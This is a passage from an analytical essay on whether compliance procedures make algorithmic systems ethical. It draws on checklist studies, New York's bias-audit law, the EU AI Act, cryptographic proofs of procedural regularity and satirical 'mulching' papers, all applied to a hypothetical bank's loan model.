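Chance could explain the fall in deaths in Ontario, but that doesn't show the checklist did nothing there, although people often read it that way. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The plausible effects range from a 20% cut in the odds of dying to a 3% increase, so the study rules out anything close to a halving but not a smaller benefit that any hospital would want.

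Part of the difference comes from the patients. About six in ten of Ontario's operations were on people who went home the same day, many of them for eye surgery, compared with only one in ten in the 2009 study. Same-day patients rarely die. But deaths among Ontario's inpatients also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%. The hospitals' starting points probably mattered more. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four hospitals in poorer countries. At the four in rich countries, which included one in Toronto, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, and chance could explain that drop too.

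The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In 2009 each hospital had a local project leader and its managers' backing. Before the checklist arrived, the researchers told the leaders where their hospitals were weak, and the local teams then taught staff how to use it. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require team training. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's headline, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, indicates that Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, didn't believe figures like these.

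Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed it. Careful use may have saved lives, but the difference could also arise because teams skip items most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people tend to work more carefully when they know that researchers are studying them. At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out six basic safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after they started using the checklist. The staff may have talked to each other more, or the drop may have been due to chance.

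*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019) is a BMJ debate between researchers from the two studies. Haynes and Atul Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths among surgical patients fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. (A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, gives the figure as 36.6%.) Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement. England made the checklist compulsory early but gave hospitals little help with it. Staff there almost always recorded using it, but used it well only in some places.

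David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the impressive results come from selected hospitals. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that finished a voluntary programme of training and coaching, but did not change across the state as a whole. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run than those that drop out. The only randomised trial published by then, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no clear fall in deaths. An earlier review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found no consistent improvement.

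On balance, the evidence suggests that the checklist helps where hospitals put work into it. But nobody has separated its effect from that of the training, coaching and motivated managers that came with it, and Haynes and Gawande largely accept this. The bank can learn from Ontario and England. The head of lending could make the fairness test compulsory and have signed forms for 98% of releases within months, but that figure would not show that engineers ran the test carefully, let alone that the bank refused fewer women who would have repaid.

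### Who benefits from a quality system?

Unlike a checklist, ISO 9001 covers a firm's whole quality system. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, workforces and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

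ISO 9001 was associated with large gains for the firm, decent gains in employees' pay and very little improvement in their safety. This isn't surprising, because the standard exists to make sure that customers get what the firm promised them, and injured workers aren't customers. People the bank refuses aren't customers either, so a quality system could make its lending faster and more consistent without helping them, unless somebody wrote their interests into the requirements.

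Matching similar firms doesn't remove every difference between them. Companies that seek certification may already have better managers, which would help explain why they survive. But good managers presumably also prevent accidents, so the standard's own effect on safety may be even smaller than the measured one.

Levine and Toffel also worked on a study of government safety inspections in California. According to Capital & Main, inspected firms saved an average of about $355,000 in injury claims and compensation for lost work, compared with similar firms that had no inspection. The state had chosen the workplaces at random, so better management can't explain the difference. The researchers found no harm to profits or jobs. A safety inspector looks for hazards and can fine a firm that ignores them, whereas an ISO 9001 auditor checks whether the firm has a sound quality system and follows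 it.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. If the bank uses software covered by the law to rank job applicants at its New York office, it must hire an independent auditor to test the software every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

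The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

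In the example, the ratio for women just meets the four-fifths threshold from American employment guidelines. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, although it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can hide large differences among the top scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply to the bank and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the bank interviews only the top 100, and these are 70 men and 30 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

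#### Counting the audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search for audits as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

No one can know whether 95% of employers broke the law, because it gives them too much discretion. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. The bank could avoid an audit by declaring that its recruiters give the software's ranking and the interview equal weight, and no outsider could check. A rival that used the same software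 but gave the ranking slightly more weight than the interview would need an audit.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because nobody can tell from a missing audit whether the employer has broken the law. The employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might have put the audit where nobody can find it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaves out most employers of cooks and warehouse workers.

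One company replied that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York because of the law. This is small evidence that the law changed practice, though applicants benefited only if the company's recruiters were fairer than its software.

#### What the published audits contain

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. The published audits are probably not typical, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. That decision may have reduced the clients' legal risk. By Wright and colleagues' calculation, the city's fine for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

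Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is closer to the students' result than it looks, because an audit contains many ratios. If 3% of all ratios were low and spread at random, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 46% chance of including at least one low ratio.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose the software selected half of the men and 200 of the 400 women, a ratio of 1.0, but another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If those applicants were all women and were all rejected, the software selected only 200 of 600 women and the true ratio is 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check this way might be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this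 is the worst case. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

A few audits were close to worthless. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and some auditors gave random scores to imaginary applicants. Random scores will average about the same for every group, even if the software treats real applicants unequally.

#### Did anyone enforce the law?

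The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, even though applicants can hardly complain about software that nobody has told them about. In early 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

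*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so they have a commercial reason to expect it. The Comptroller's findings are independent of that interest.

All of this evidence concerns compliance. Nobody has shown whether New York employers discriminate more or less than they did before July 2023. The audits can't settle this, because they don't record how the software treated people before the law. Gerchick and colleagues also found 2024 follow-up audits for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and for those 13 they often couldn't tell whether the software had changed between audits.

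### What Europe will ask engineers to write down

The European Union's AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which would include the bank's loan model. Under Article 17, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that developed it, must have a quality management system and set it out in written policies, procedures and instructions.

The article lists 13 things that the system must cover. For an engineering team, the main ones are:

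- how the team designs the product and checks the design
- which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often
- how it collects, labels, stores and prepares data
- how it identifies and manages risks
- how it monitors the product after release and reports serious incidents
- who is responsible for each of these.

Banks that follow the EU's existing rules on internal governance automatically satisfy most of Article 17, but they must still have the risk management, monitoring and incident reporting it requires. Many banks already document their models heavily, so meeting the listed requirements may take less new work than it appears.

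Article 17 requires the bank to have a test procedure but does not set the passing result, so the bank would choose between a three-point limit and a ten-point one. Providers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to agree that the limit is sensible.

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023, applies the methods of ISO 9001 to AI. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, which ISO 9001 doesn't require. An annex lists 38 controls, several of which require engineers to record the system's requirements and design, its test results, the origin of its data and what it does in use. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

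A certificate covers the management system, not the product, so a certified bank could still have a model with a five-point gap. It also does not prove compliance with Article 17, and European standards bodies have been writing a separate standard for that purpose.

Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, turned the Act's requirements into a procedure that a team could follow. They wrote it for an early draft of the Act, so it is no guide to the final legal text, but it is still one of the clearer pictures of what such an assessment involves. The team works through five stages in the life of a system, from design to retirement, and produces three documents:

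1. An internal review protocol records what the team did at each stage to prevent failures, and how it would respond to one. The firm keeps it confidential.
2. A summary datasheet describes the system's purpose and performance for a public EU database.
3. An external scorecard tells customers and others about the system's purpose, values, data and governance. Publishing it is optional.

The procedure makes the team state openly where it traded one value against another, which would be useful at the bank. But outsiders can't see the most informative document. Floridi and colleagues also write that a standardised process lets firms avoid "the most common failure modes". They present this as a premise, and the Ontario study is a reason to want evidence for it.

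#### Which duties apply in December 2026?

The AI Act's bans, for example on some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk AI systems, including Article 17, were due to follow on 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The rules will now apply to high-risk uses such as lending and hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The bank therefore has no duty under Article 17 in December 2026. If it runs a chatbot, it must still make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. The older laws on discrimination and data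 protection also still apply to its loan model.

Because of the delay, nobody can yet say whether Article 17 works. Some firms have prepared for it anyway, but firms that write their procedures two years early are unlikely to be typical.

### When the paperwork becomes the point

Privacy law shows how such requirements could fail. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues that companies often meet their legal duties with policies, impact assessments, training records and audits that do little to protect anyone's privacy. Because the laws use broad terms, companies and their consultants can decide what counts as compliance, and they tend to choose measures that are easy to document. Regulators and courts may then accept the documents as proof of compliance.

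This is symbolic compliance, an idea Waldman took from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures, and judges increasingly treated these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

An engineer at the bank might finish a loan model on Thursday and learn that Friday's release needs an impact assessment. She might then copy last year's assessment, change the dates and file it. The bank would have a complete record, but the assessment would have had no influence on the model.

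Waldman's evidence shows how this happens but not how common it is. It also can't show what companies would have done without the law, and they might have treated people's data even worse.

Defenders of documentation reply that records give regulators and courts something to enforce. A principle such as "be fair" is hard to use in court. A lawyer can much more easily use a test report showing that the gap was five points, the limit was three, and someone signed off on the model's release anyway. Floridi and colleagues expect firms to use the internal protocol as evidence when someone challenges a system, and a court could order the firms to disclose it.

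Facebook's history supports both sides. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to hire outside assessors to review its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme's controls effective for 2015 to 2017, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. The assessment failed as a safeguard, but the settlement also gave the Commission specific promises to enforce, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking them.

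New York's experience also supports the reply, though indirectly. Employers who pay for an audit and then hide it evidently think that someone could use it against them. But a firm can also protect itself by never finding out what an audit would show, which Wright and colleagues call deliberate ignorance. The same fear of liability keeps some companies from looking for hazards. Lawmakers could promise that published audits won't be used against the firms that publish them. This would probably produce more audits, but it would also make them much less useful to an applicant who wants to sue.

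Records help most when a firm can't avoid creating them and someone outside the firm has the power, time and skill to read them. New York could fine employers, but its staff missed most of the possible violations among 32 companies. Deng and colleagues advise lawmakers to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". A hiring law might do this by requiring employers to meet a minimum impact ratio as well as publish their own. But a minimum would give employers a reason to choose whichever data and cutoff put them just above it.

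### Measuring harm directly

Researchers could test whether a law like New York's reduces discrimination without relying on employers' own figures. For decades, economists have sent employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and counted the replies. They could do this in New York and in nearby cities that have no such law, before and after a change in enforcement. If the gap in replies shrank only in New York, that would be good evidence that applicants were better off. The method would also detect discrimination by recruiters, which the audits don't cover.

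The postponement similarly gives European regulators until December 2027 to record how often lenders refuse people who go on to repay a loan from another lender, how many borrowers fall into arrears, and how these figures differ between women and men. Credit bureaus and lenders already hold much of the data. If regulators start collecting it only once Article 17 applies, they will be able to count the firms that have a quality management system but will have no earlier figures to compare with the results for those firms' customers.

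## Can a system pass every check and still be unethical?

Even if the bank runs its tests, certifies its quality system, applies the same rule to every applicant and does everything else a regulator could ask, its business could still be cruel. These checks cover how the bank lends, but not whether it should be selling this kind of loan to these people.

### What procedural regularity guarantees

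Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, give the idea of procedural regularity its exact sense. A bank has it when its decisions follow "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". The idea comes from the American law of due process, under which rules must be general and not aimed at one person. Kroll and colleagues break it down into four guarantees:

1. The bank uses the same rule for every decision.
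2. It fixes and records the rule before it knows who will apply.
3. Anyone who has the rule and an applicant's data can reproduce the decision.
4. If the rule involves chance, no interested party controls the random numbers.

Publishing the model would provide only part of these guarantees, because an applicant who had read every line of the code still wouldn't know whether the bank had used it on her. Rivals could also copy the published model, and applicants could learn to game it.

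Kroll and colleagues propose two cryptographic tools instead. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the bank takes the file *m* that contains its rule, picks a long random number *k*, and computes

*c* = *H*(*k*, *m*)

Here *H* is a public function that scrambles any file into a short string of characters, and nobody knows how to reverse it. The bank publishes *c*, which reveals nothing about the rule. If the bank later reveals *m* and *k*, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that this is the rule it sealed. The bank can't substitute a different rule, because finding another file that gives the same string is practically impossible.

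The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, but doesn't want to tell him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. Ben ends up convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

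The bank could combine the two tools like this:

1. Before taking any applications, it seals its model and cutoff in a commitment, A, and publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When a woman applies, it seals her income, debts and job history in a commitment, B.
3. The model refuses her, and the bank seals that result in a commitment, C.
4. The bank produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C. It sends her the proof and the three strings.
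5. She, or a consumer group with the right software, checks the proof. They also check that A matches the string the bank published and sent to everyone else.
6. If she sues, a court can order the bank to open the commitments and confirm that nobody has changed the contents.

The bank could also give her the opening keys for B and C, so that she can see whether it recorded her income correctly.

This would expose an employee who secretly used a harsher cutoff for a neighbour he disliked, or a bank that switched to a fairer model after a complaint and claimed to have used it all along. It would not cover branch staff who overrule the model, because their reasons aren't in the sealed rule.

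Suppose the sealed rule is "refuse every woman". The bank can still complete all six steps. If *x* is an applicant's data, *y* the decision and *f* the rule, procedural regularity requires that *y* = *f*(*x*) for every applicant, with *f* fixed in advance. This hardly limits what *f* can be. It must not single out a particular person, but it can exclude all women. The woman would receive a valid proof that the bank had judged her by the same rule as everyone else, but she wouldn't learn what the rule was because it is sealed.

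Kroll and colleagues write that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that software can match its specification perfectly even when the specification is unlawful or socially unacceptable. Regularity is still useful, because a court can examine one recorded rule much more easily than a thousand separate hunches. An LSE blog post argues that computerised decisions can be easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats, and that regulators should require programs to be open to inspection, as they do with vehicles and buildings.

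The same tools can also prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that a decision would have been the same if the applicant's recorded sex were different. These proofs have become much more practical since 2017. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved the fairness of a secret model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. In *ZK-SR117* (2026), Uddin, Orpita and colleagues proved the size of a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between groups' overall approval rates, on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. The proof did not reveal the model or the data, and its result was within about 0.3 percentage points of the true figure.

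But somebody still has to choose what to prove. The loan model that treated groups A and B equally under equalised odds had a 12-point gap in demographic parity, and cryptography can't determine which figure matters. Kroll and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to policymakers. A proof also shows only that the bank calculated correctly from the data it sealed, and that data may be wrong. Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records had distorted the fairness figure, and they had to clean the data before the proofs meant much.

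### The mulching satire

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a research paper, presents an extreme case of this problem. An imaginary company, Logan-Nolan Industries, plans to solve food shortages and population ageing by turning old people into nutritious slurry. Its software looks for people with few social connections, picks out those who appear to be over 60, and sends drones to collect them. The public reacts badly, so the company asks researchers to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

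The researchers first check fairness and find that the software selects 44.6% of cisgender white men, but only 11.2% of cisgender African-American women and under 4% of every transgender or non-binary group. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and afterwards the rate for every group is between 41% and 57%. Keyes and colleagues leave readers to notice that the rate for cisgender white men is still 44.6% and every other group's rate has risen, which means the company has reduced the bias by killing more people.

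The bank could do something similar. Its model approved 83% of the women who would repay and 88% of the men who would. The bank could close the gap by refusing another 300 of those men, which would lower their approval rate to 83%. The model would then pass its fairness test, but no woman would be better off.

To make the system accountable, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a human operator considers any objection. Relatives then have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them another old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, a website lets the public try out the model, and the company promises not to sue researchers who audit it.

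Near the end of their paper, Keyes and colleagues raise the objection that their own method treats every failure as a problem of implementation and ignores "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

The argument behind the joke is that checks on fairness, accountability and transparency cover how a system pursues its purpose, but some purposes are wrong however well a system pursues them. A system can therefore pass all of these checks and still be unethical. The argument is valid, and a single example, even an invented one, is enough to support it. The example doesn't show how often this happens at real companies.

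The mulching example is also a weaker argument against quality assurance than it looks. Fairness, accountability and transparency are principles, and an engineer told only to "be fair" could mulch people fairly. "Do not kill people" would have stopped the project whether it was written as a principle or a requirement. Hazard analysis would also have caught the problem, because it starts by listing the people affected and what they could lose, and an honest list would include their lives. The company could avoid this only by counting just the people it had selected by mistake, as its appeals process does. The analysis therefore depends heavily on who writes the list of losses.

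Real cases are harder to recognise. Suppose the bank introduces a £1,000 loan on which a borrower can pay £50 a month in interest without reducing the debt. A borrower who does this for two years has paid £1,200 and still owes £1,000. The bank makes most of its money from people who never fully repay the loan, so it trains a model to find them. The model approves women and men at the same rate, the bank explains every decision, and a person hears every appeal. The product may be defensible, because some borrowers have nowhere else to borrow. But someone who checked only fairness, explanations and appeals would have no reason to ask whether it is.

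### How far does ethics resemble safety?

Supporters of quality assurance can answer that safety engineers also had to learn to look beyond whether a product works as designed, and that they made planes and factories much safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the 2017 article, examines what AI companies could learn from past disasters. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, and AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper's examples suggest that safety work is less tidy than its admirers think, and that this is partly why it resembles ethics more closely than critics of the analogy recognize.

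Safety engineers start from a list of losses. Everyone agrees that a passenger's death is a loss, but people have argued fiercely about which losses a manufacturer must answer for. Before Nader's book, the American car industry blamed crashes on drivers and roads. Nader insisted on counting harm to pedestrians and injuries from the "second collision", in which passengers hit the inside of the car. The industry had not treated these injuries as a problem of car design. Kroll, Smart and colleagues conclude that safety is not neutral, and that the definition of a loss should be open to democratic discussion.

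Ethical disagreements can persist even when people agree on the measurements. The bank's critics and defenders could accept every figure for groups A and B and still disagree about whether the bank had wronged anyone. In safety testing, by contrast, people who agree to count pedestrians also agree that a pedestrian's death is a loss.

Safety engineers also have to decide how much risk to accept. A common standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, this roughly means a firm must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. To apply the standard, somebody has to put a value on a life. Kroll, Smart and colleagues warn that this kind of risk management can make a danger seem acceptable by giving an impression of control.

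Sometimes a judgement about acceptable risk is also a judgement about fairness. Most pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are far less accurate on darker skin. Researchers had earlier considered the error acceptable, and the American regulator did not issue a formal alert until 2021. An engineer who checked only whether the average error was acceptable would have overlooked which patients it affected most.

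Harm is usually easier to measure in safety than in ethics. Investigators can count crashes, but the bank can't count all the people it wrongly refused. Ethical measures can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. One American model, used to select patients for extra medical care, took the cost of their past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients' care had cost far less than that of other equally ill patients, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. But safety engineers have measurement problems too, since a plant that has gone ten years without an accident may just have been lucky.

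The contrast is sharper for incident reporting. Everyone notices a plane crash, and aviation and medicine have schemes that protect people who report hazards. But an applicant refused by a bank can't tell an unfair refusal from a fair one, so she doesn't know there is anything to report, and the bank would have to look for unfair refusals itself.

An organization would also have to accept what its tests found. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

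One strength of safety regulation is that independent regulators can stop a release, though they often do so late. They grounded Boeing's 737 MAX-8 for well over a year, but only after fatal crashes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues write that business pressure had led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem. The company had argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. Kroll, Smart and colleagues say that safety reviewers at AI companies don't even have a veto.

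Software engineers who keep online services running often work with an "error budget", which is close to a veto but protects reliability. If a service is supposed to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately made difficult, and they must afterwards review what happened. The bank could treat its three-point fairness limit in the same way. However, error budgets work because leaders want a reputation for reliability and downtime drives customers away. Kroll, Smart and colleagues think that outside pressure, such as regulation, is necessary where a firm's interests conflict with such a limit, as the bank's might.

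Liability is better established in safety, but it can fall on the wrong person. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The bank's branch staff could be in this position if they had to approve hundreds of recommendations a day with no way to check them. If the £1,000 loan is legal, a borrower who has paid more than she borrowed may have nobody to sue.

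Like safety, ethics requires contested judgements, honest reporting and someone with the power to say no. The main differences are that the people harmed often can't tell, and that people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a wrong was done. Safety-critical industries have also had much longer to build institutions, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues observe that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering".

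Some researchers go further and treat AI ethics as part of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) attributes this view to Weidinger and colleagues and objects that many projects to prevent harm from AI don't use engineering methods. A campaign to ban the £1,000 loan, for example, wouldn't use them but might protect more borrowers than any test of the model.

### Why rules still need judgement

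Better institutions would not remove the need to think about the rules themselves. In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) makes this argument about three things companies call ethics: setting rules in codes of conduct, following them in design, and checking compliance through boards and audits. Alpsancar thinks all three need continuing reflection, and that companies leave very little room for it.

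When a company sets rules, someone has to decide who may write them, whose traditions they reflect and who must obey. Alpsancar draws on a study by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, who found that prominent AI codes treat the technology's arrival as inevitable, so that society can choose only whether to build it well or badly. Such a code gives a company no reason to consider dropping a line of business, and the satire makes the same criticism in its mulching example.

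Engineers who follow the rules have to choose among plausible interpretations of each value and justify their choice. Once people start using the product, the engineers may discover that they chose badly, so Alpsancar wants them to treat every ethical assessment as provisional.

Checking compliance can focus attention on less important decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of about 40 outside experts, reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove. Critics whom Alpsancar cites say the board draws attention away from how Meta designs its news feed and personalises advertisements. Even if the board reviews posts carefully, it may have no say over these design choices.

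Alpsancar also borrows a comparison between law and technology from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. A driver can ignore a red light to help someone lying in the road, and a court can decide later whether that was justified, but people who use software usually have to follow its rules. This suggests a drawback of procedural regularity. Applying a sealed rule without exception stops a bank from favouring the manager's friends, but it also stops staff from approving the nurse whose agency shifts the model has misclassified as unstable work. But discretion also allowed staff to refuse women who had returned from maternity leave, so the bank would need to record and review every exception.

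Alpsancar concludes that self-regulation by industry "must fail" to give AI development real ethical direction. That is too strong for an argument that rests on a reading of other people's research, much of it about a few very large companies. The more modest claim, that rules can't replace judgement and that judgement needs time and institutional support, is convincing. But Alpsancar gives engineers mostly questions to guide their next steps, such as whose voices count and whether anyone needs the technology. These are good questions, but a team could discuss them indefinitely without reaching a decision.

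### Building the missing questions into a procedure

Defenders of quality assurance can reasonably reply that a procedure can include these questions. It can require people to deliberate, listen to those affected and consider not going ahead.

Some procedures already require deliberation. In test-driven ethics, people discuss each set of results, and the PRAISE template draws on reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. A simpler method is the premortem, in which a team imagines its project has failed and each member suggests why. This lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. At the bank, someone might imagine a newspaper story about a woman who had paid £1,200 on a £1,000 loan and still owed the full £1,000.

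However, a procedure can't make the disagreement sincere. Kroll, Smart and colleagues cite experiments in which assigning one member of a group to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was just part of the exercise. An official critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Listening to affected people can work well. Wikipedia volunteers helped shape ORES, a system that rates the quality of edits. They raised problems, tested early models, adjusted settings and relabelled training data, which resolved many biases and errors. But the project's organisers had set it up to act on what the volunteers said. Kroll, Smart and colleagues contrast ORES with a 2025 study of the American AI industry by Kallina and colleagues, which found that companies mostly consulted people late and about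 matters of commercial interest. The companies rarely included people who, like a bank's refused applicants, were affected by a product but didn't use it.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), written by two of the researchers from the mulching paper with new colleagues, satirizes this kind of consultation. It describes an imaginary company that lets each of 32 communities choose the values by which its software selects people for mulching, but not whether to mulch anyone. The company discards complaints as outliers and replaces them with computer-generated survey answers. It awards its models a badge that cites ISO 9001, and a plaque in its lobby advises staff whose model fails an evaluation to change the evaluation. One satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." Hong and colleagues object to treating the design of values as a technical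 problem, though they explain in a serious footnote that they don't consider all work on aligning AI with human values evil.

Not proceeding is therefore the most important of the three options. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) distinguishes abandoning a system from repairing it, and defines abandonment as a decision from above to stop developing or using a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below". According to *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), earlier research on 40 public cases found that campaigns to abandon an algorithm tend to go through the same six stages. In these cases, organisations abandoned systems in reaction to concern about harm. Public cases leave out projects that companies dropped before anyone outside heard of them, and *To Build or Not to Build?* sets out to study why companies do this.

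The bank could make the decision earlier, before any engineer started work on a new loan. A committee whose members' pay didn't depend on lending would read a short description of the proposal, hear from debt advisers and former borrowers, and have the power to refuse. It could also approve a small trial with a fixed end date. This would resemble the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's suggestion, which Alpsancar endorses, that society treat new technologies as experiments.

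If the committee wanted to refuse the £1,000 loan, it would need a principle, such as "a bank should not profit from keeping people in debt". It couldn't cite a failed fairness test, because nobody would have built the model yet. The procedure can determine who considers the question, when, and what happens if they say no, but not how they should answer.

The replies therefore succeed by bringing principles back in, but the engineer no longer has to work out alone what a principle requires. The committee applies it to a specific proposal, explains its reasons in writing, and either gives her a set of requirements or rejects the project. Some decisions depend on the principle more than others. Rerunning last year's test on a retrained model hardly depends on it. The bank's choice of a fairness measure, or of which losses to count, depends on it much more, and the committee's decision whether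 to sell the loan at all depends on it almost entirely.

The committee could still become a formality. If it approved all 60 proposals it saw in five years, perhaps the bank's staff had learned not to send it bad ones, or perhaps nobody was seriously considering the question. An outsider could probably find out which by checking the minutes of a few meetings for a proposal that somebody changed or withdrew because of what a borrower said.
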